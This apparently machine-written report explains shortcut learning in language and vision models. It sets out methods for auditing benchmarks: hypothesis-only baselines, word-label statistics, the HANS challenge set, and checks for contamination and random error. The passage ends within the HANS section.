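# Shortcut learning in language and vision models: how to detect it when evaluating a model or a benchmark

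## What a shortcut is and how a test score can hide it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reach right answers by a rule other than the one its testers intended. The rule works because some feature of the test, such as a word, the look of one answer option, or the scenery in a photograph, happens to correlate with the right answer. On a benchmark (a fixed set of questions researchers use to compare models), a model with such a rule can score as well as one that has the ability being tested. The difference shows only on questions where that correlation is missing.

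In one example from a widely used language test, the first sentence describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The second sentence, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", contradicts the first. A model can identify the contradiction by comparing the sentences. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the people who wrote these sentences often used a negation when they needed a contradiction, so a model can also get the right answer from the word "not" alone.

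A school science question asks which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only the four options, without the question. It correctly chose the car engine, and its written reasoning was that most of the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the outlier.

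A well-known example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels a commercial image-tagging service returned for three photographs of cows. For the photograph taken on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For the two taken by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also contains a controlled experiment.

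### The three tasks

The sentence pair belongs to the entailment task, also called natural language inference. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, and for its successor, MultiNLI. Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers in a hurry fall back on habits, and those habits leave a pattern in the data.

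In multiple-choice answering, an item is one test question with its options. The stem is the text of the question, the key is the correct option, and the distractors are the wrong ones. In object recognition, the model must name what is in an image, usually from a fixed list of categories. This report also uses "item" for a sentence pair or a labelled photograph. A cue is any feature of an item that predicts the right answer, such as the word "not" or the shape of a cow, whether or not the test's makers wanted to reward it.

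### Levels of decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines the shortcuts in cases like these as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A decision rule is whatever relation between input and answer a model applies. A shortcut relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in the test, so it fails when that cue is missing or points to a wrong answer.

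Their toy example makes the definition exact. A small neural network learns to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. Several rules are then available:

| Rule | Fits the training pictures | Passes new pictures from the same source | Works when position and size vary freely |
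|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | no | no | no |
| Memorise each training picture | yes | no | no |
| Go by position | yes | yes | no |
| Count the white pixels | yes | yes | no |
| Go by shape | yes | yes | yes |

The levels are nested. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those pass a test from the same source, and only some of those still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level, passing the test from the same source, but fails when conditions change. The network in the example learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the answer.

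Most benchmarks use a same-source test. Their makers collect one body of data and split it at random into a training part and a test part, so that both follow the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Such a test detects memorisation but cannot separate the last two levels. A rule's score is the share of items it labels correctly, so the scores of the intended rule *f* and the shortcut *g* can differ only if the two rules give different answers on some test items. The star-and-moon source never produces a star at the top left, so *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) on every picture it can produce. Both rules therefore score 100 percent, however many pictures the test includes.

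In real data, a few cows do stand on beaches. A model that relies on grass loses a few points on these exceptions, which looks like ordinary model error. A shortcut can also raise the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the skin may not have contained, so the best possible score on same-source data required using it. A same-source test would rank a model that used the ink above one that used only the skin.

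Their main finding concerns the milder situation, in which a good rule and a bad one score the same. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting values. The models scored about the same on same-source data but behaved differently under changed conditions. Knowing the data, the training procedure and the score is therefore not enough to know which rule a model has learned.

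Testing a model under changed conditions can show whether it learned the intended rule or a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three designs for such tests. A stratified evaluation splits the existing test by some feature and compares the parts, for instance cows on grass with cows elsewhere. This needs no new data if the existing test contains enough exceptions. A shifted evaluation takes its items from a different source. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at some locations. Its error rate was 19 percent on images from the same locations on other days and 41 percent on images from locations it had never seen. A contrastive evaluation changes one thing at a time in individual items and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

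Accuracy can fall under changed conditions for reasons other than a shortcut. New camera sites differ in lighting and camera type as well as in scenery, and new items may be harder. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of this sort should have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The third condition is advice on where to spend effort, and someone auditing a single model can ignore it because a changed-condition test that the model passes is also informative.

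The definition depends on which rule counts as intended, and Geirhos and colleagues say that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition and proposes one. This need not be much of an obstacle for an auditor, as long as someone writes down beforehand what the test should measure.

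### Presence, use and share of the score

People who report that "the benchmark has shortcuts" may be answering any of three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The questions are whether the cue is present in the test, whether this model uses it when it has the full input, and how much of the score depends on it.

Whether a shortcut is present depends on the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MultiNLI, which means the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high with the word as without it. Another way to show that a shortcut is present is to hide part of every item. Given only the hypotheses, a simple classifier labelled about 67 percent of SNLI correctly, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label.

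Two models trained on the same data can rely on different surface patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten patterns that predict labels in MultiNLI and tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on that data. For each pattern, a separate language model rewrote items to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the tested model's probability for the associated label then fell reliably. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. The pattern that neither used ("always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) had an odds ratio of about 10, far above that of "never" alone. The counts may be somewhat high, since an edit that removes one pattern often removes others, but this does not affect the finding that the two models differ.

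Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person forced to do the entailment task without the premise. That person will learn to exploit cues in the hypothesis, but may well do the task properly when given both sentences. To test how a model behaves with both sentences, the researchers picked SNLI items that a weak model had solved from either the hypothesis alone or isolated words and short phrases. They then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. With the full input, a RoBERTa model got between 76 and 90 percent right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42 percent for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough, with only 50 items of each kind, but the model was clearly using the premise most but not all of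 the time.

Geirhos and colleagues adapted a rule from animal psychology, which says that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but showing that a shortcut could explain a score doesn't prove that the model used one. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat success on partial input as a warning sign rather than proof of a shortcut.

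The third question is how much of the score depends on the cue. An evaluator can measure this by scoring the model on the test, neutralising the cue, and scoring it again. The difference between the two scores is the part that depended on the cue. It cannot exceed the share of items that carry the cue, so a word found in 4 percent of items accounts for at most 4 percentage points. Gururangan and colleagues noted that even the words that best predicted the label in the entailment data were not very frequent, so a large effect there has to come from many small cues together.

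Shortcuts sometimes don't affect a comparison between models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and flagged items that strong models could solve from the options alone, without inferring the question. Dropping these items left the ranking of ten models unchanged and lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 87.8 to 87.7 percent. This is reassuring about the ranking, but only for cues that this method can find.

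### Contamination and chance

Two other problems make a score misleading, and they call for different remedies. One is contamination, which means that the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. In terms of the levels above, the test becomes more training data, so a rule that relies only on memorisation appears to pass. New items from the same source can distinguish contamination from a shortcut, because memorised answers don't help on them but a shortcut works as well as before.

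In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) separated memorization from shortcut use without writing new items. They gave four openly available models each question with the correct answer repeated as all four options, with blank options, or with no options. A model could do well only if it remembered the letter of the answer. The models beat the baseline of always giving the most common letter in just one case, and only narrowly. But when they saw the options without the question, they beat that baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Memory of the exact items was therefore a poor explanation for the options-only scores, although the researchers concede that their test would miss training on items with reshuffled options. The result also doesn't carry over to later models, because the questions have had more time to enter their training data. The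 BenchMarker audit found 47 percent of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, word for word or nearly so on the web.

Random error, the simplest of the three, comes from the luck of which items the test contains. A model that gets 75 percent of 1,000 items right has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Four times as many items would halve that margin but would not reduce the effect of a shortcut, which is the same in every sample from the source. Chance also matters in an audit that removes suspect items, because removing any items changes the score a little. Balepur and colleagues therefore compared each cleaned benchmark with a version from which they removed the same number of items at random, averaged over 100 draws.

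### The order of an audit

The checks depend on one another, so the sequence matters.

1. State what the score should show. For the exothermic item this might be that the model knows which everyday object releases heat through a chemical reaction. Without such a statement no cue is illegitimate.

2. List the cues that should not suffice: an option that stands out from the rest, a negation, a pasture. Correlation alone does not put a cue on the list. In film reviews Ravuru and Srivastava found words with odds ratios of about 5 for positive or negative verdicts, but these were sentiment words, and sentiment is what that task measures.

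3. Test for presence. Count how often the cue goes with each label, or hide the stem, premise or image and see whether accuracy stays above chance. A high result is a warning. A low one is weaker evidence than it looks, because some cues are visible only in the complete item, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber pointed out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019).

4. Test for use, with the full input and separately for each model. A cheap first step is to look at items where the cue is present but the right answer is a different one, and see whether the model gives the cue's answer too often. Edited items come next. The gas-stove swap does not belong here, since the stem was hidden both before and after it. It showed that the options gave the key away, and left open whether Gemini relies on that when it can read the question.

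5. Correct the score or the test, then repeat the third step. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue pointing the other way.

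## Checking whether half of an entailment item gives away the label

An entailment label describes how two sentences relate, so one of them alone should not be enough to predict it. The usual check is to train a classifier on only the hypotheses, called a hypothesis-only baseline, and see whether it beats guessing. This is the best-known partial-input test, a test that scores a model on items missing a part that should be necessary. When the classifier beats guessing, the usual cause is an annotation artefact, a pattern that people or programs left in the data by the way they wrote the items.

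### How workers wrote the hypotheses

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI from captions of Flickr photographs (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). They showed about 2,500 workers captions without the photographs and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false). Because workers wrote one caption per label each time, the three labels are almost equally common, and always guessing the same label gets about a third of the items right.

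In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same procedure to build MultiNLI, but took the premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The hypotheses were written by 387 workers. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test set has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

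Gururangan and colleagues worked out from the words which strategies workers had used for each label. For entailment, workers replaced specific terms with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and turned exact numbers into "some" or "at least". For neutral, they added a detail that the premise left open, often an adjective like "tall" or a clause giving a reason or purpose. For contradiction, they negated something or wrote that the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The dogs example in the instructions already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and the researchers think it gave workers the idea for these strategies.

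*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found the same three habits in SNLI with a different search method. It also notes that in data made from captions, the premise is usually treated as a full description of the people and actions in the scene. This may help explain why Gururangan and colleagues found that the word "cat" was a sign of contradiction. Many captions were about dogs, and if such a caption covers everything important, a hypothesis that mentions a cat is false.

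Hypothesis length is another cue. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, probably because workers made them by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier can use length, but it can't detect copying because it doesn't see the premise. The challenge set HANS was built to test whether models rely on this kind of word overlap.

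Ordinary quality control does not find these artefacts, because an artefact does not make any single item wrong. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers, and in 98 percent of cases at least three of the five labels agreed, which is good evidence that the labels are right. "Nobody is in a pool", for example, contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool, and the problem only becomes visible when someone counts how often "nobody" appears with each label.

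### Predicting the label without the premise

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber set out the procedure in four steps.

1. Decide which part of the item to keep.
2. Cut every training item and every test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training items.
4. Score it on the shortened test items.

The evaluator then compares the score with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy from always predicting the most common label. Step 3 is easy to skip but important. A model trained on full pairs has never seen an item without a premise, so it may fail on one for reasons unrelated to the data. The classifier also has to see many of the dataset's own hypotheses to learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

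Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67 percent of SNLI correctly, about twice the majority-class rate. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9 percent on the matched part and 52.3 percent on the mismatched, against about 35 percent for the majority class. The small difference between the two parts suggests that most of the cues came from the workers' habits rather than the topics.

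In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this test on ten datasets, using a neural network that reads only the words of the hypothesis, in order. On six of the datasets, the network did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
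| SNLI | workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | programs generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | programs replaced words with paraphrases | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| SICK | rules edited existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
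| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a possible referent | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |

The largest gains over the majority class are in the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to order. But the cause of a gain differs between datasets, and accuracy alone does not identify it. FN+ contains few words that give the label away, and the classifier apparently learned to recognise bad grammar instead. The dataset's makers used a program to swap in paraphrases, and bad paraphrases produced both the "not entailed" label and broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". When Poliak and colleagues read a sample, 88 percent of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

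SPR's hypotheses, by contrast, state properties, for example that some experts were sentient or that a campaign was sentient. Anyone can judge these without the premise, because people are sentient and campaigns are not. The classifier scored 86.6 percent, higher than the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6 percent), so the test doesn't require the premise. But the classifier relied partly on knowledge about the world, which Poliak and colleagues treat as a different kind of problem from a writer's habit, so an auditor who finds a high score should read some of the items before naming a cause.

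Replacing the workers with a language model does not solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested three datasets whose hypotheses came from language models. In one experiment, a simple word-based classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 82 percent on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 64 percent on SNLI itself. BERT, trained the same way, scored 88 percent compared with 72. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to give away the label in much the same ways as the crowd workers' hypotheses, but more consistently.

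### Easy and hard items

The classifier can also split a test into easy and hard items. Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis and hard if it had not, then scored three leading models of the time on both parts. The best, DIIN, got 86.5 percent of all SNLI items right, 93.4 percent of the easy ones and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. On the matched part of MultiNLI, it got 77.0 percent right overall, 87.6 percent of the easy items and 64.1 percent of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts.

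That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The hard items are the ones fastText got wrong, so a model that always gave fastText's answer would score zero on them. DIIN got almost three quarters of them right, so it must have used something else there. Its lower score on the hard items could mean that misleading cues led it to wrong answers, but these items may also be harder for a careful reader, and the split cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

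Reporting only the score on hard items leaves out the easy items that a model gets wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) offers a more complete accounting. It examines language models used as judges to find the error in the record of an AI agent's failed task, and compares each judge with a simple predictor that does not do the intended task. It notes that the difference in accuracy equals gains (items only the judge gets right) minus losses (items only the predictor gets right). If we apply this to SNLI, DIIN's gains over fastText are 72.7 percent of the hard third, or 24.0 points, and its losses are the 6.6 percent of easy items it missed, or 4.4 points. The difference is 19.6 points, which matches the gap between 86.5 and 67.0 apart from rounding.

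### Measuring how much one word gives away

To find out which words a hypothesis-only classifier could be using, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word *w* and each label *c*:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / ( *p*(*w*) · *p*(*c*) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Dividing both by *p*(*w*) gives log [ *p*(*c* | *w*) / *p*(*c*) ], so PMI compares the label's share among items with the word to its share overall. PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label.

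PMI has a weakness with rare words. A word that occurs once has a perfect association with whatever label it happened to get. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts, which pulls rare words towards zero. The number 100 is a judgement call. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard significance test instead:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

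Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is the standard error, or how much *p* would typically differ from *p*₀ by chance.

Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses, and 88 percent of them (about 95) were in contradictions. The difference from chance is 0.88 − 0.333 = 0.547, and the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 108) = 0.045, so *z* = 0.547 / 0.045 ≈ 12.

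The usual *z* threshold of about 2 is too low because SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and many would pass it by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to about 5. "Sleeping" is still far above it. The table compares "sleeping" with a rare word from the same counts and with an invented common word. The PMI values use natural logarithms and no smoothing.

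| Word and label | Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping", contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 12.0 |
| "opposing", entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.2 |
| invented common word | 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 5.7 |

PMI ranks "opposing" first, although five occurrences are too few to conclude anything. The *z* test accounts for the small count, and it also picks out the invented common word, which PMI would place near the bottom. SNLI has many real words like it. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose.

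A high *z* shows that a correlation is unlikely to be luck, but in a dataset of half a million pairs, even very small correlations can have a high *z*. Guessing the favoured label for the invented word would be right 36 percent of the time instead of 33, which would hardly affect a model's score. An auditor should therefore report the share and the frequency alongside *z*. The formula also assumes that the occurrences are independent. In SNLI the average worker wrote more than 200 hypotheses, so a word that one worker favours can get a higher *z* than the evidence supports.

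Gardner and colleagues also explain why a larger dataset does not reduce the bias. They imagine a task with two labels in which a particular word should carry no information about the label. A writer thinks of items at random, but when the word appears with the label that seems unnatural for it, the writer drops the item with probability *r* and thinks of another. Half of the items with the word initially have the natural label. All of these survive, but only a share of 1 − *r* of the other half does, so the natural label's share of the surviving items is 1 / (2 − *r*). This is 50 percent without any bias, 67 percent when *r* is one half, and 100 percent when *r* is 1. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more items from the same writers leaves the bias unchanged and makes it easier to detect and to learn.

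To test whether a model had learned to associate such words with labels, the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher for the high-*z* words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers admit, so the test shows that the model has these associations but not how much they affect its predictions on full sentence pairs.

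### Which correlations are faults

A list of words with high *z* doesn't show which of them are a problem. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that all of them are. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single feature alone, and they argue that language understanding should be tested on such problems. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They grant that using the correlation is sensible for someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they want it removed from tests of whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

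Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this groups very different correlations together. In his example, "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the correct label. Eisenstein thinks the correlations to remove are those in which a feature predicts a label that is invariant to it.

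We can put numbers on this with his toy model of restaurant reviews. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and 80 percent of those about pizza are. Reviewers are direct 90 percent of the time, writing "was delicious" for praise and "was disappointing" for a complaint. In the other 10 percent they use a negation, so praise becomes "wasn't disappointing" and a complaint becomes "wasn't delicious". Then 90 percent of reviews containing "delicious" are positive, compared with 80 percent of those containing "pizza". By the standard of Gardner and colleagues, both words are faults, and "delicious" is the worse one. Under Eisenstein's criterion, only "pizza" is a fault. A model that relies on it will fail in a town where people prefer sushi, while "delicious" will remain useful as long as reviewers are mostly direct.

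Meeting the stricter standard in this model would also require half of all praise to be phrased as negated complaints. Eisenstein shows that the number of such balancing conditions grows with the grammar, so real text almost never meets them. Gardner and colleagues make an exception when they apply their test to a grammar task. A phrase starting with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", and they say that this strong correlation is not an artefact, because the language works that way. They needed knowledge of the subject to make this exception, the kind of knowledge that Eisenstein says any definition requires.

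Eisenstein's criterion has trouble with negation, though, which is the best-known cue. In one example, the premise says that a woman is selling sticks, and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Deleting "not" changes the correct label, so the label is not invariant to negation, and the correlation between "not" and contradiction would pass as legitimate by this criterion. Eisenstein concedes that neither view singles out negation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on. It argues that a model should not ignore features of the second kind, and that we should not expect them to be uninformative.

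The correlation between negation and contradiction is a fault in SNLI because of where it came from. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The effect of "not" on the label also depends on the premise. If the woman in the example were giving her sticks away, the same hypothesis would be entailed. A model should respond to the word, but it is using a shortcut if it treats negation as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise.

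In an audit, the *z* test works best for listing suspect words. Someone who knows the task then has to check whether swapping each word would change the right label, and whether the correlation would exist outside this dataset. The standard of Gardner and colleagues is more reasonable for entailment than for reviews, because an entailment test is supposed to be about two sentences. The test's makers can pair the same hypothesis with different premises, so that each label is right for at least one pair.

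### When the hypothesis alone is not enough

Feng and colleagues showed how a hypothesis-only classifier can miss even an obvious cue, using a version of SNLI that they had deliberately broken. They added one code letter to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that the two letters together reveal the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
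| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither letter alone gives any information about the label. If the items consist only of the letters, premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers both score at chance, but a model that sees both letters can score 100 percent without understanding anything.

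The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, in the real data. A hypothesis-only BERT labelled 70.1 percent of SNLI correctly. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, so the model solved 15 percent of the items it had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but in the training data, children near a camera tend to be smiling, and hypotheses that have them crying are labelled as contradictions.

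The result also depends on the classifier. On SNLI, fastText reached 67 percent and the BERT models between 70 and 72. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how much the hypotheses give away about the label, and a weak classifier can lead to an underestimate.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures through entailment items, may draw too strong a conclusion from a low score. With both sentences, two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models had F1 scores between 77 and 88 (F1 combines how many of a label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label). With only the hypothesis, they scored between 21 and 29, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But a model without useful information should score around chance, not below it. The models may have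 given the same label most of the time, perhaps "neutral", which is a sensible answer when there is no premise. On a balanced test with three labels, always giving one label yields an average F1 of only 16.7. The conclusion would be much safer if a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses also failed to predict the labels.

Fact verification has a similar structure, in which a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes the earlier finding that on FEVER, a widely used fact-verification dataset, classifiers that see only the claim remain competitive with models that also read the evidence. It adds that earlier audits have mostly looked for artefacts in the claim or the hypothesis. The paper itself examines items labelled "not enough information". If dataset makers create these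 items by pairing claims with unrelated evidence, a model can recognise them by the mismatch, and a claim-only test will not reveal this shortcut.

### When the hypothesis alone is enough

Srikanth and Rudinger used the rewritten premises described earlier to test a separate question, whether a model that receives both sentences uses both. In one item, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is a contradiction. The new premise has her sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

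RoBERTa followed most of these changes, while a bag-of-words model that also saw both sentences got only 16 percent of the rewritten SNLI items right. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had picked items whose original versions the bag-of-words model or the hypothesis-only classifier had solved. They repeated the experiment on a related task, in which a model decides whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75 percent of 300 rewritten items right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of its errors may be due to faulty items, since the person who checked the new labels did not always agree with the person who wrote them. But RoBERTa remained confident in the old answer on a small group of rewritten items, and the researchers think strong artefacts overrode the context in those cases.

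These results are for a model trained on the dataset. A language model that answers entailment questions without such training has had less opportunity to learn the habits of SNLI's writers, so a high hypothesis-only score is even weaker evidence about how it works. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests its judges by editing the record of an agent's run so that one cue moves while the real error stays where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be the reason. The paper also measures accuracy after the edit, because a judge that depends on the cue may pick a third place, which is neither the cue's new location nor the error's.

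## Testing whether a model equates shared words with entailment

A model that reads both sentences can use the number of words they share, a cue that neither sentence contains by itself. Figures from Gururangan and colleagues imply that about 96 percent of the SNLI hypotheses made up entirely of the premise's words are entailed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set for testing whether models rely on this cue. On a challenge set, the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

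### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests for three heuristics, or rules of thumb. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any stretch that forms a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

| Heuristic | Entailed pair | Non-entailed pair |
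|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

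The heuristics are nested, because every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of shared words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore gets all three non-entailed pairs in the table wrong, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic gets just the pair about the sleeping actor wrong.

McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect models to learn these heuristics from MultiNLI. In its training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for the subsequence heuristic and 1,004 to 58 for the constituent heuristic, or about 95 percent each. About half of the 261 contradicting pairs have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care".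 A model can learn a separate rule for those pairs and keep the heuristic for the rest.

These pairs make up only 0.6 percent of MultiNLI's training data, so a test set from the same source would barely show whether a model handles them correctly. However, a milder rule, such as treating more overlap as a sign of entailment, would affect many more items.

### How HANS works

For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled in each of the 30 templates 1,000 times, which produced 30,000 items. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis.

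The vocabulary consists mostly of people and simple actions, so that swapping the nouns never produces an absurd sentence. Otherwise, a model could reject an implausible hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without using the premise. Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in every grammatical role that the templates need.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, but models trained on MultiNLI choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction. The researchers took the model's most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment, because the line between those two is often unclear. For example, if "The judge helped the actor" is true, "The actor helped the judge" is neutral because the help may have gone both ways. But many readers would take the first sentence to imply that it went only one way, which would make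 the second a contradiction. Merging the labels before training instead of afterwards gave similar results.

An evaluator has to report accuracy separately for the entailed and non-entailed halves. A model that answers "entailment" every time gets all 15,000 entailed items right and all 15,000 others wrong:

(15,000 + 0) / 30,000 = 50 percent

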